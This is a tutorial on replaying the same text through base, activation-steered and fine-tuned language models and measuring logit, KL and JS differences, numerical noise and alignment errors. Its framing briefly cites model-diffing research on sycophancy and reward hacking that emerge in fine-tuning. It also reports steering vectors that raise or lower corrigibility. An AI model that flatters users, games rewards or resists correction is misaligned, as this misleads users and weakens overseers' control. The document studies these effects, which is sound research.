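# Comparing the next-token predictions of base, steered and fine-tuned language models on the same text

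## Base, steered and fine-tuned models, and what it means to compare them

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Developers can change how a trained model behaves in two main ways. Fine-tuning continues its training on new data, which alters its weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine what it computes. Steering leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. Researchers can measure the effect of either method by giving the original and changed models the same text and comparing the probabilities each assigns to the next piece at every point.

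Much of the interest in such comparisons comes from safety research. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) expected the effects of fine-tuning to be easier to understand than the model as a whole, because fine-tuning uses far less computation than the original training. They also noted that many worrying behaviours emerge during fine-tuning, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing the intended task). Their methods examine a model's internal activations, whereas comparing next-token probabilities requires only the model's outputs.

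### From text to a next-token distribution

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), "cat" becomes token 1777. The model then replaces each token number with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. In Llama 2 7B Chat, an open chat model from Meta used in many steering experiments, each vector has 4,096 entries.

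There is now one vector at every position in the text, and the model's layers (Llama 2 7B Chat has 32) revise these vectors one after another. Each layer makes two additions. Its attention heads collect information from the current and earlier positions and add the result. Its feed-forward network then transforms the vector at that position alone and adds a second result. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. With h(ℓ) for the residual stream after layer ℓ at one position:

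h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) bases its whole account of the architecture on this picture. Steering relies on it too, because if layers work by adding to the stream, an experimenter can also add to it.

After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one set of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of raw scores, the logits, one per token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

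p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i. The full set of probabilities is the next-token distribution.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the last logit rises by 1, the probabilities become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, so the first token loses nine points of probability although its own logit didn't change. If all three logits rise by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same. A token's probability can therefore fall entirely because another token's logit rose, which matters when comparing two models token by token.

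To write text, a model also needs a rule for picking one token from the distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The new token is added to the text, and the model runs again. Ferrando and colleagues explain that the probability of a passage is the product of its next-token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. Two models with the same next-token distribution in every context would therefore be interchangeable for generating text. Experimenters can't test every context, so they test a sample.

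### Additive steering

To steer a model, an experimenter picks a layer and replaces the residual stream there, each time the model runs, with

h' = h + αv

where h is the original residual stream, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength, a number whose sign sets whether the push goes towards a behaviour or away from it. The later layers then compute on h' instead of h.

Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed v from two prompts with opposite meanings, such as one about love and one about hate, by subtracting the model's activations on the second from those on the first. A single pair gives a noisy vector, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs. Their method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), is now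 the usual one.

One of the datasets that Braun uses to explain CAA concerns short-sightedness. A question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, as options (B) and (A). The experimenter makes two copies, ends one with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient answer, and runs the model on both. At the position of that final letter, the experimenter records the residual stream at the chosen layer, then subtracts the patient recording from the impatient one. The steering vector is the average of these differences over all the questions, which equals the difference between the two averages:

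v = mean of h on examples showing the behaviour − mean of h on examples showing its opposite

Both members of a pair share the entire question, so the subtraction cancels most of what the question contributes, but it does not cancel the answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate their recordings by whether the letter was A or B. If the impatient answer were always (B) in a dataset, the resulting vector would partly encode "B".

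They then added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification by humans) raised the average probability of the matching answer on 50 held-out questions from 0.57 to 0.83 with a multiplier of 1, and lowered it to 0.45 with a multiplier of −1. The sycophancy vector worked much less well. Both adding and subtracting it slightly reduced the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 and 0.56 respectively. Panickssery and colleagues also found that large multipliers made the model's free-form writing worse, and they kept to a limited range.

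Without a correction for scale, the same value of α can be a relatively small change to the residual stream in one model and a large change in another. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, notes that raw CAA vectors vary in length across behaviours and layers, and that the scale of the residual stream varies with depth and across models. Raj therefore rescaled the vectors within each layer to a common length and reported steering strength as a fraction of the typical length of the residual stream at that layer.

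### Fine-tuning, and two senses of "base model"

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, training it only to predict the next token. Post-training then turns it into, for example, a chat assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on pairs of prompts and example answers, which makes similar answers more probable. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) named and described reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The program gives a fixed reward to each correct attempt and zero to the rest, and training makes rewarded attempts more probable.

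Steering adds a single direction to the model's activations and has no effect when α is zero, whereas fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. The predictions of base, steered and fine-tuned models can still be compared, because all three take in tokens and produce a distribution over the same vocabulary, provided that fine-tuning has not changed the tokenizer.

The term "base model" causes some confusion because it has two meanings. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers new to language models, defines it as a model trained only to predict text. Hugging Face, a large public repository of models, asks people who upload a fine-tuned model to list whatever model they started from as its "base model". The example in its *Model Cards* documentation, zephyr-7b-beta, is itself a chat model.

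The same paper can use "base model" in both senses. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on narrow topics and tested whether an AI agent could work out the topic from the change in activations. In their method section, the base model is the model before that fine-tuning, usually a chat model. In a later experiment, it is Qwen3 1.7B Base, which has had no post-training, so the difference in activations includes the effects of chat training as well as the narrow topic. The agent did about equally well with either base model in this experiment, though the traces of the topic were weaker against the pretrained model. Chat training could easily hide the traces of a subtler change.

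From here on, "base model" means the model before the change under study, and "pretrained model" means one with no post-training. When someone steers Llama 2 7B Chat, the base model is Llama 2 7B Chat without the steering vector.

### Why both models must read the same text

A next-token distribution depends on the model and on the text so far. If both differ, you can't tell from the distributions alone which caused the gap, so the comparison can be misleading. For example, suppose a base model and a copy steered towards gloomy stories both continue the sentence "The climbers reached the hut at dusk and". The probabilities in this example are made up, and each word counts as one token for simplicity.

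| Text so far | Next token | Base model | Steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ... at dusk and | lit | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| ... at dusk and | found | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| ... at dusk and lit the | stove | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| ... at dusk and found it | stove | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| ... at dusk and found it | locked | 0.31 | 0.45 |

When the base and steered models each write freely with greedy decoding, their text is the same up to "and". Their most probable next tokens then differ, which makes this a disagreement position. The base model continues with "lit the" and the steered model with "found it". For the next word, the base model gives "stove" a probability of 0.46 and the steered model gives it 0.001. Steering seems to have almost eliminated the expectation that a hut might have a stove, but the two probabilities are conditioned on different text.

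The third row shows that steering did not do this. After "lit the", the steered model gives "stove" a probability of 0.42, almost as much as the base model does. After "found it", the base model gives "stove" 0.001, the same as the steered model. Nearly all of the gap came from the difference in text. The effect of steering is visible only within a row, where both models have the same text. Steering made "found" more likely after "and", and "locked" more likely after "found it".

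Even when every model reads the same text, the result depends on which text is used. In the example, the effect on "stove" is a loss of 0.04 after "lit the" and nothing after "found it", and both results are correct for their context. Researchers therefore choose text according to what they want to learn. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compares models before and after RLVR on text that the RLVR model wrote, to find out how much the base model's predictions would have to change for it to write the same text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models over general text unrelated to the fine-tuning, to discover what the fine-tuning was about without knowing the topic beforehand. At each position it computes the logit difference, which is the fine-tuned model's logit for a token minus the base model's logit for the same token. Other studies compare the full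 distributions, with measures such as KL or JS divergence.

Two models whose predictions agree closely on fixed text may still behave differently when each writes its own. On fixed text, a model that would have chosen a different token still gets the original one as context for its next prediction, so one different choice doesn't lead to more. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of compressing passages so that a language model can reproduce them, reports that 99% token accuracy on fixed text was not enough for correct reproduction. The few errors were mostly in the first positions, and when the model continued from its own output, they compounded until nearly every later token failed to match. Comparing tokens position by position can overstate the divergence, since one extra word shifts everything after it, but the passages did diverge.

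Even if two models' most probable tokens differed at only 4% of positions, with each position independent of the others, greedy decoding would produce the same 100 tokens from both less than 2% of the time.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version of it after RLVR on mathematics problems. They built each response one token at a time, with both models scoring the same text at every step. Where the models' most probable tokens differed, they inserted the RLVR model's token; everywhere else they sampled from the base model. Insertions made up about 4% of the tokens. Yet when each model generated responses on its own, the base model got 10.00% of its attempts right on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the RLVR model got 19.32%. The RLVR model's responses were also twice as long, averaging 6,504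 tokens to the base model's 3,248.

The mixed responses scored 18.44% and averaged 6,217 tokens, although the base model had supplied 96% of their text. According to Zhang and colleagues, this happened because each inserted token became part of the text the base model had to continue, so an early insertion could change everything written after it.

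## Running two models over the same text

In a replay, the experimenter fixes the text beforehand, so neither model chooses any tokens, then runs each model over it and records what each one predicts at every position. One pass per model is enough, because each prediction depends only on the tokens before it.

### The procedure

1. Choose a text and convert it to a list of token numbers once. Both models receive this list.
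2. Run the base model over the list and collect its logits at every position.
3. Run the changed model over the same list. For a fine-tuned model, this means loading the other set of weights. For a steered model, it means keeping the base model's weights and attaching a hook to the chosen layer. A hook is a function that runs every time the layer does, and this one adds αv to the layer's output at the chosen positions.
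4. Pair the two sets of logits by position, and drop the positions outside the comparison, such as the prompt.
5. Compute the difference at each remaining position, and save either the full logits or a smaller set.
6. Run the base model over the list a second time, to find out how much two runs of the same model differ.

If a model wrote the text, the list in step 1 should hold the token numbers the model produced. Converting them to text and tokenizing again may give a different list, because a model can produce two tokens for a word that the tokenizer would encode as one.

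*Logit comparison*, documentation from Modular, a company that makes software for running AI models, includes a full script for comparing two versions of a model. It checks whether the model gives similar logits in Modular's software and in PyTorch. At each of five steps, the script appends the Modular version's most probable token to both inputs, even where the PyTorch version would have picked another. Both versions have the same weights, so any difference comes from the software.

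Storing the full logits for a 1,000-token response takes 300 megabytes per model, assuming a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per logit. For *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team sampled 32 responses to each problem in the AIME competition. A year's 30 problems would give 960 responses, and even at 1,000 tokens each, their logits would fill about 290 gigabytes per model. The team instead compared truncated distributions, keeping only the top-p set at each position, which is the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen fraction p.

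Truncation also matches how the models generate text, because the team sampled from the same top-p sets. But it assigns zero probability to a token just outside a model's set, which can make KL divergence undefined. This is one reason the team used JS divergence. *Sparse but Critical* reports that the main pattern held with other values of p and with estimates of the full distributions. An experimenter who can fit both models in memory can avoid the problem by computing the difference directly from the full logits and saving only the result.

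### Whose text to replay

Like the Qwen Pilot Team, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, replayed text that a fine-tuned model had written. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, responded to mathematics and science problems by greedy decoding. They then ran three much smaller models over its responses: a pretrained model, a version tuned to follow instructions, and a small reasoning model. Because greedy decoding always picks the large model's most probable token, a disagreement position was any position where the small model's most probable token differed from the text. The small models have about a twentieth of the large one's parameters, however, so their disagreements may reflect size as well as training. The small reasoning model gives some idea of how much size contributes.

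When the text is sampled from one of the two models, the choice of model affects the result in a predictable direction. On average, a model assigns a higher log-probability to its own samples than any other model does, so text from either the base or the changed model will tend to be less likely under the other, whichever model is better. *Sparse but Critical* reports that after SFT, the largest differences tended to fall where the base model was uncertain, but cautions that the base model may have been uncertain partly because the text was in another model's style.

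The choice of text also determines what the measurements add up to. Suppose an experimenter samples responses from model P, sums the KL divergence from P to Q over every position in each response, and averages the totals. The Qwen Pilot Team prove that the result is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. Sampling from Q and measuring from Q to P gives the divergence in the other direction, which is generally a different number. Neither result holds for greedy or top-p text, because that text isn't sampled from the model's full distribution.

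Text written by the base model is useful for comparing several steering strengths or layers, because the experimenter can test all of them in the same contexts. But this text may never reach the contexts that steering would lead to. In the climbers example, replaying the base model's sentence would miss the increased probability of "locked", which appears only after the steered model's "found it".

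Unrelated text, such as web pages, favours neither model, can be used to compare any number of models, and needs no chat prompt. But a behaviour that appears only in answers to users may barely affect predictions on a news page, so a small difference on web text is weak evidence that a model's chat behaviour is unchanged. Replaying both models' own responses as well takes two more runs and shows whether the finding depends on the text.

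### Which positions to steer

A steering vector added at one position also affects predictions at later positions. At every layer, the model computes vectors called keys and values from the residual stream at each position, and attention heads at later positions use them. Steering only the prompt therefore changes the prompt's keys and values in every layer after the steered one, which shifts the predictions throughout the response.

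*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a way to steer a model by editing its KV cache, which stores the keys and values of text the model has already processed so that it needn't recompute them for each new token. Cache steering edits the cache once, after the model has processed the prompt, and makes no further changes while the model generates text. The usual form of steering keeps adding a steering vector during generation.

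Steering only the prompt shows how changing the model's processing of it affects predictions on the response. Steering only the response, as in CAA, leaves the processing of the prompt unchanged, but the effect still builds up, because the prediction after 200 response tokens depends on 200 steered positions. Steering both combines the two effects and is what a simple hook does by default, because it runs on all text that passes through its layer.

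The model predicts the first response token at the last position of the prompt. If steering starts at the first response token, that prediction is the same as the base model's, whatever the value of α. In a test where the first response token is the answer, "A" or "B", steering would seem to do nothing.

Steering code written for generation can also go wrong in a replay. During generation, a model usually processes the prompt in one block and then the response one token at a time, so a programmer can steer the response by adding the vector only when the model processes a single token. In a replay, the model processes the whole text in one block, so the same code would never add the vector. Giving the hook an explicit list of positions is safer.

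### When the two models expect different prompts

Chat models take prompts in a template, a fixed format with markers that show who is speaking. A steered model uses the same template as its base model, but models at different stages of training may use different ones. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) print the templates they used to give the same mathematics problems to different models. The prompt for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B puts the problem between user and assistant markers, then opens a section for the model's thinking. The prompt for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct begins with a system message giving the model's name and maker, and has no thinking section.

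There are two main ways to compare a chat model with a pretrained one. Using the chat template for both models gives them the same context tokens, but the pretrained model may never have seen the template's markers, so some of the measured difference may come from the unfamiliar format. Giving each model the prompt format it expects avoids this problem, but the models then share only the response tokens, and the different prompts also affect the result.

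Running one model twice over the same response, once after each prompt, shows how much the prompts contribute. If the chat model's predictions after the two prompts differ from each other nearly as much as they differ from the pretrained model's, the comparison mostly measures the effect of the template. The experimenter should count positions from the start of the response, because a token's position in the full text depends on the length of the prompt.

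### Misaligned tokens

Off-by-one errors are easy to make because tools index their outputs differently. In PyTorch, the logits at a position predict the next token. vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, can return log-probabilities for text the user supplies. It lists each log-probability at the position of the token being scored, and gives none for the first token because nothing comes before it.

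| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | climbers | reached | the |
| PyTorch logits here predict | climbers | reached | the | hut |
| vLLM log-probability here scores | (none) | climbers | reached | the |

Pairing the two outputs by position would compare one model's prediction for "reached" with the other's prediction for "climbers", producing very large differences almost everywhere. A quick way to check for this mismatch is to compare predictions in the middle of a long word, where both models should be nearly certain of the next piece.

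A subtler fault is an extra beginning-of-text token. Many tokenizers add this token automatically, and some chat templates already contain it, so a prompt that goes through both can start with two. If only one model's input has the extra token, its positions are all shifted by one. Even after the experimenter realigns them, the extra token may change the model's predictions for reasons unrelated to its training. Comparing the two lists of token IDs before running the models catches both problems.

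Two models that split text the same way can still have different vocabularies, because fine-tuning sometimes adds new tokens and developers often pad the unembedding matrix with unused rows to reach a convenient size. The experimenter can then check that the tokens the models don't share have almost no probability, drop them, and apply softmax again. If the tokenizers split text differently, the experimenter can't compare predictions position by position, but can still compare the probabilities of whole words or passages.

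Modular suggests looking at the average and maximum KL divergence together when logits don't match. A high maximum with a low average points to a single bad position, while high values of both indicate a systematic difference. Comparing the two models' outputs layer by layer then shows where they first differ.

### Getting predictions out of fast software

PyTorch gives full logits and accepts hooks, but it is slow for large experiments. Engines such as vLLM are much faster but return less. *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?*, an answer on vLLM's forum, explains that the prompt logprobs setting scores each token of a fixed text without generating anything, so it can be used for replay. The user chooses how many of the top tokens to see at each position. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs*, which documents the company's inference library, lists a similar setting and another, off by default,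 that returns the full logits for every prompt token.

A short list of top tokens limits what an experimenter can conclude. Suppose an engine returns 20 tokens per position, and a token with a probability of 0.05 in the steered model is missing from the base model's list. Its probability in the base model is at most that of the twentieth token but could be far lower, so the size of the increase is unknown. The missing tokens are also likely to be the ones whose probability changed most. vLLM also lets users name up to 128 tokens to track per request, which is enough to follow the letters of a multiple-choice answer but not to find unexpected changes.

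Standard vLLM also cannot change a model's activations, as Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *vLLM Hook v1*. Their plug-in adds this ability and lets users set the layers, vector and steering strength separately for each request. By default, it builds steering into the precompiled graphs of operations that vLLM runs on the graphics processor (GPU). Ordinary PyTorch hooks work only in the slower eager mode, which issues operations one by one. A hook attached while vLLM was replaying precompiled graphs would have no effect, so the steered model would behave exactly like the base model. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) also built a steering framework on vLLM, *EasySteer*, and measured it as 10.8 to 22.3 times faster than existing ones.

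Caching can hide the effect of steering. vLLM's prefix cache saves the keys and values for the start of a text and reuses them when a later request starts with the same tokens, according to a forum answer, *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*. A replay sends the same tokens in both requests, so unless the software keeps steered and unsteered requests apart, the steered run could reuse keys and values from the base run and lose most of the steering effect. If the steered run went first, the base run could reuse its steered values. Results that change with the order of the runs are a sign of this problem, which switching off the cache fixes. According to vLLM's project blog, programs that patched the engine to read its activations often had to disable prefix caching and automatic batching anyway.

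### Why the same model gives different numbers

Even when everything is aligned, two runs of one model can produce slightly different logits. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 returns 0.1.

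Sources disagree on why the order changes between runs. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to parallel threads that finish in different orders. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, quotes that explanation but calls it incomplete, because running a model on a GPU normally involves no operations whose result depends on which thread finishes first. Its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result each time. They attribute the changes mainly to batch size, the number of texts the GPU processes together. GPU programs, called kernels, divide long sums differently for different batch sizes, and on a shared server the batch size depends on how many other people are using it. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation.

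The company's researchers also asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding, and got 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After they replaced the kernels with versions that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. A test that took 26 seconds with standard vLLM took 42 seconds with the faster of their two versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, another inference engine.

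Both models should process the text in the same way. Kernels may add numbers in a different order when a model reads 1,000 tokens at once than when it writes them one at a time, and this can change the logits. It is therefore better to replay the text through both models than to compare logits saved while one was writing with logits from the other's replay.

Precision matters as much as batch size. Models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps seven bits for a number's digits, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format FP32. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with greedy decoding on a set of mathematics problems, using 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The responses diverged between combinations on over 90% of the problems in BF16 and on 2.2% in FP32.

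One of their examples shows how coarse BF16 is. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, after the same text, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The gap in the first run corresponds to a logit difference of 0.125, the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32, so one rounding step turned a clear preference into a tie. In a replay, a flip like this would appear as a disagreement position, though no one had changed the model. A steering effect on logits much smaller than 0.125 may also be rounded away or rounded up to a full step.

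FP32 takes twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in BF16 and converting them to FP32 as the model uses them. This was nearly as stable as FP32 and used 34% less memory.

### How large the noise is

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the noise in a way that suits replays, because every comparison had a shared context. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside other randomly chosen prompts and compared the probabilities only up to the first token where any run diverged. The gap between the highest and lowest probability over the 50 runs was below 0.01% for about 90% of the ten most probable tokens at each position, but it reached 5% for roughly 1% of them.

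The low figure partly reflects how many tokens have almost no probability. Fu and colleagues found that the noise in the logits was about the same for likely and unlikely tokens, and that softmax then reduced it for probabilities near 0 or 1. A small change δ in one token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 changes by about 0.025 and a probability of 0.99 by about 0.001. Noise in probabilities is therefore concentrated where the model is uncertain, which is also where a small real change could alter the most probable token.

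The noise was similar across four models, four types of GPU and four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. The evidence on batch size conflicts. Fu and colleagues found more noise as batches grew from 2 to 16 on one GPU, while Yuan and colleagues, testing batches of 8 to 32 on two or four GPUs, found more noise in smaller batches. Kernels switch methods at particular sizes, so both findings may be right for their own set-ups, and neither gives a figure that other experimenters can reuse.

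### The noise floor and the α = 0 control

Experimenters can measure the noise by running a control in the same set-up as the experiment. For a fine-tuned model, they compare the base model with itself. For a steered model, they run the hook with α set to 0. Any difference between the two runs is the noise floor, and an effect counts only if it is clearly larger.

The control is still necessary with a larger sample. Signed errors in a logit partly cancel over many positions, but KL divergence is never negative, so noise keeps its average above zero. In Modular's sample output, the average KL divergence between two runs of the same model in different software is 0.0007 to 0.0012, depending on the prompt. During an RLVR run, Thinking Machines Lab found a KL divergence of about 0.001 between the software that generated the model's responses and the software that trained it. The figure fell to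 0 when the company made the two match exactly. An average of 0.001 between a base model and a fine-tuned one, with the two models run in different software, could therefore be entirely noise.

The repeat run used to measure the noise floor should have a different batch size from the first run, or group the text with different neighbours. Repeating an identical batch on the same machine may give a floor of exactly zero, but only because the rounding errors repeat too. A fine-tuned model has different weights, so its rounding errors differ even if training changed nothing of interest. Deterministic kernels have the same limitation because they make the errors repeatable, not smaller, whereas FP32 does make them smaller.

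Setting α to 0 tests the arithmetic and, because the hook still runs, also shows whether attaching it changes the precision of the activations or moves the model from precompiled graphs to eager mode. It can't detect a vector added at the wrong layer or positions, since adding zero has the same effect everywhere. Two further checks can catch some of those mistakes. A large α should produce an obvious difference, which confirms that the hook runs. Before the first steered position, the steered model should match the base model to within the noise floor, because steering can't affect earlier predictions. If it doesn't, the positions are misaligned, the hook is steering more of the text than intended, or one run has reused the other's cache.

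## Measuring the difference between two next-token distributions

Replaying the same text through both models gives a list of logits from each at every position. Several measures can reduce the difference between the two lists to a single number, and a change that is large on one measure may not show up on another.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Steering or fine-tuning then adds 2 to B's logit and leaves the other two unchanged. Softmax exponentiates logits, so this multiplies B's weight by e², or about 7.39, raising it from 0.20 to 1.478. The three weights now add up to 2.278, and dividing each by that total gives new probabilities of about 0.307 for A, 0.649 for B and 0.044 for C.

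### Logit and log-probability differences

The logit difference for token i is the changed model's logit minus the base model's:

Δᵢ = z′ᵢ − zᵢ

In the example, the logit difference is 0 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, which is what the change added to each logit. But training doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. If the change had also added 5 to every logit, the differences would be 5, 7 and 5, and softmax would give the same probabilities as it does without the extra 5.

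| Token | Base probability | Changed probability | Logit difference | Logit difference with 5 added to all | Centred logit difference | Log-probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.307 | 0 | 5 | −0.67 | −0.82 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.649 | 2 | 7 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.044 | 0 | 5 | −0.67 | −0.82 |

The last two columns are the same with or without the extra 5. Centring subtracts the average logit difference over the whole vocabulary, so a constant cancels. The log-probability difference compares the models after softmax has already removed the constant. With pᵢ for the base probability and qᵢ for the changed one:

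log qᵢ − log pᵢ = Δᵢ − log Σⱼ pⱼ exp(Δⱼ)

The last term is the logarithm of the 2.278 above, or 0.823, which every token loses when the probabilities are rescaled.

The two corrections behave differently in a real vocabulary. Raising one logit by 2 among 150,000 tokens barely moves the average, so the centred differences would be almost exactly 2 for B and 0 for every other token. This makes them useful for finding the tokens whose logits a change directly affected. However, the average counts every token equally, so a change that lowers the logits of thousands of tokens with negligible probability raises all the centred differences. Log-probability differences are barely affected by this, but they show A falling even though its logit did not change.

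An experimenter who cares about only two tokens, such as the answer letters of a multiple-choice question, can avoid the problem by measuring the change in the difference between their logits. Here B's logit rises by 2 relative to A's, which multiplies the odds of B against A by 7.39.

Neither kind of difference reflects how likely a token is. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in ten million has a log-probability difference of 4.6, far larger than B's, but the model will still almost never produce it.

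Modular also compares the raw logits using the mean absolute error (the average size of the logit differences) and the cosine distance (how much the two lists differ in direction when treated as vectors). Both measures change when the same number is added to every logit in one list. In the example, the extra 5 would raise the mean absolute error from 0.67 to 5.67. This matters little for Modular, which compares a model with itself, but either measure could mislead someone comparing a model before and after training.

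### KL divergence in both directions

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence combines the log-probability differences into one number, weighting each by how likely the token is:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here P is the base distribution and Q is the changed one. Tokens A and C have a combined base probability of 0.8 and each lost 0.823 in log-probability, while B has a base probability of 0.2 and gained 1.177. So KL(base‖changed) is 0.8 × 0.823 − 0.2 × 1.177, or about 0.423 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q weights the tokens by their changed probabilities and gives a KL(changed‖base) of about 0.474 nats. Individual terms can be negative, as B's is in KL(base‖changed), but the total is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are equal.

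The gap between the two directions is small here but can be much larger. Suppose a token rises from 0.001 to 0.10 while all the others shrink in proportion. KL(base‖changed) is only 0.100, because it weights each token by its base probability and so gives this token's rise almost no weight. KL(changed‖base) is 0.367. KL(base‖changed) mainly reflects the loss of tokens the base model would have written, while KL(changed‖base) reflects new tokens it would rarely have written. KL(changed‖base) is therefore more useful for checking whether steering has introduced an unwanted phrase. For very small changes the two directions nearly agree.

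The full formula needs every token's probability, which fast inference engines often don't return. But KL(base‖changed) is also the average of log p − log q over tokens drawn from the base model. If the base model wrote the text by ordinary sampling, the experimenter needs to record only each token's log-probability under the two models and average the differences. This estimate is noisy, and on short texts it can be negative even though KL can't be. In the example, a single sampled token gives 0.823 four times out of five and −1.177 the fifth time.

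During training, the Qwen Pilot Team used a steadier version, according to *Sparse but Critical*. For r = q/p at the sampled token, it is

r − 1 − log r

Over the base model's tokens, r averages exactly 1, so the added terms cancel on average. In the example this estimator gives 0.262 or 1.067, depending on the token. Its average is still 0.423, and it is never negative.

### Zeros, smoothing and JS divergence

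If Q gives zero probability to a token that P might produce, the formula divides by zero and KL(P‖Q) is infinite. Softmax produces an exact zero only through rounding, but truncation also produces zeros. The Qwen Pilot Team sampled with a top-p setting of 0.7. At that setting, the base model in the example keeps only A, with a rescaled probability of 1. The changed model keeps B and A, with rescaled probabilities of 0.679 and 0.321. KL(base‖changed) is then 1.135, and KL(changed‖base) is infinite because the truncated base model can never produce B.

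Token C has zero probability in both sets, so it should contribute nothing to the sum. But a program that follows the formula literally computes 0 × log(0/0), which is undefined and makes the whole sum undefined.

A common fix is smoothing, which mixes each distribution with a tiny amount of the uniform one. Modular's script replaces each probability p with

(1 − Nε)p + ε

where N is the size of the vocabulary and ε is 10⁻¹⁰. For full distributions this changes almost nothing and protects against rounding to zero. For truncated ones it only hides the problem, since the result then depends on ε. In the example, KL(changed‖base) is about 15.0 with ε at 10⁻¹⁰ and 8.7 with ε at 10⁻⁶, when the untruncated value is 0.474.

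Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the zeros by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M is above zero wherever P or Q is, so the JS divergence is always finite. In the example, M gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.504, 0.424 and 0.072, and the JS divergence is about 0.107. The Qwen Pilot Team also preferred JS to KL because it is symmetric, so nobody has to choose a direction, and because it can't exceed log 2, about 0.693, so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average.

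JS divergence is always finite, but truncation can still change it. In the example, it is 0.327 on the truncated sets, three times its value on the full distributions. Both figures are correct. With top-p sampling at 0.7, the base model would always write A and the changed model would write B about two-thirds of the time, so their outputs would differ more than if they sampled from the full distributions. A paper that reports JS divergence should therefore state which distributions it used.

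Once two distributions have almost no tokens in common, JS stays close to its upper limit of 0.693, however much further apart they drift. KL values over the positions of sampled responses add up to the divergence between the models' distributions over whole responses, but ordinary JS values do not. The Qwen Pilot Team prove that an equivalent sum for JS requires replacing M at each position with a weighted average, whose weights depend on the probability each model assigns to the text so far.

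### Top tokens, ranks and entropy

Top-1 disagreement directly shows whether the model would write something else, which divergences don't. It is 1 at positions where the two distributions have different top tokens and 0 elsewhere, so its average over a text is the fraction of positions with different top tokens. In the example, the top token switches from A to B, so top-1 disagreement is 1.

Top-1 disagreement doesn't measure the size of the change. If two tokens go from probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499 to 0.499 and 0.501, the top token switches although KL is only 0.000008 nats, well below the noise floor of most set-ups. If they go from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.55 and 0.45, KL is 0.54 nats but the top token stays the same. Only the first change alters the text under greedy decoding, but the second has a much larger effect under sampling.

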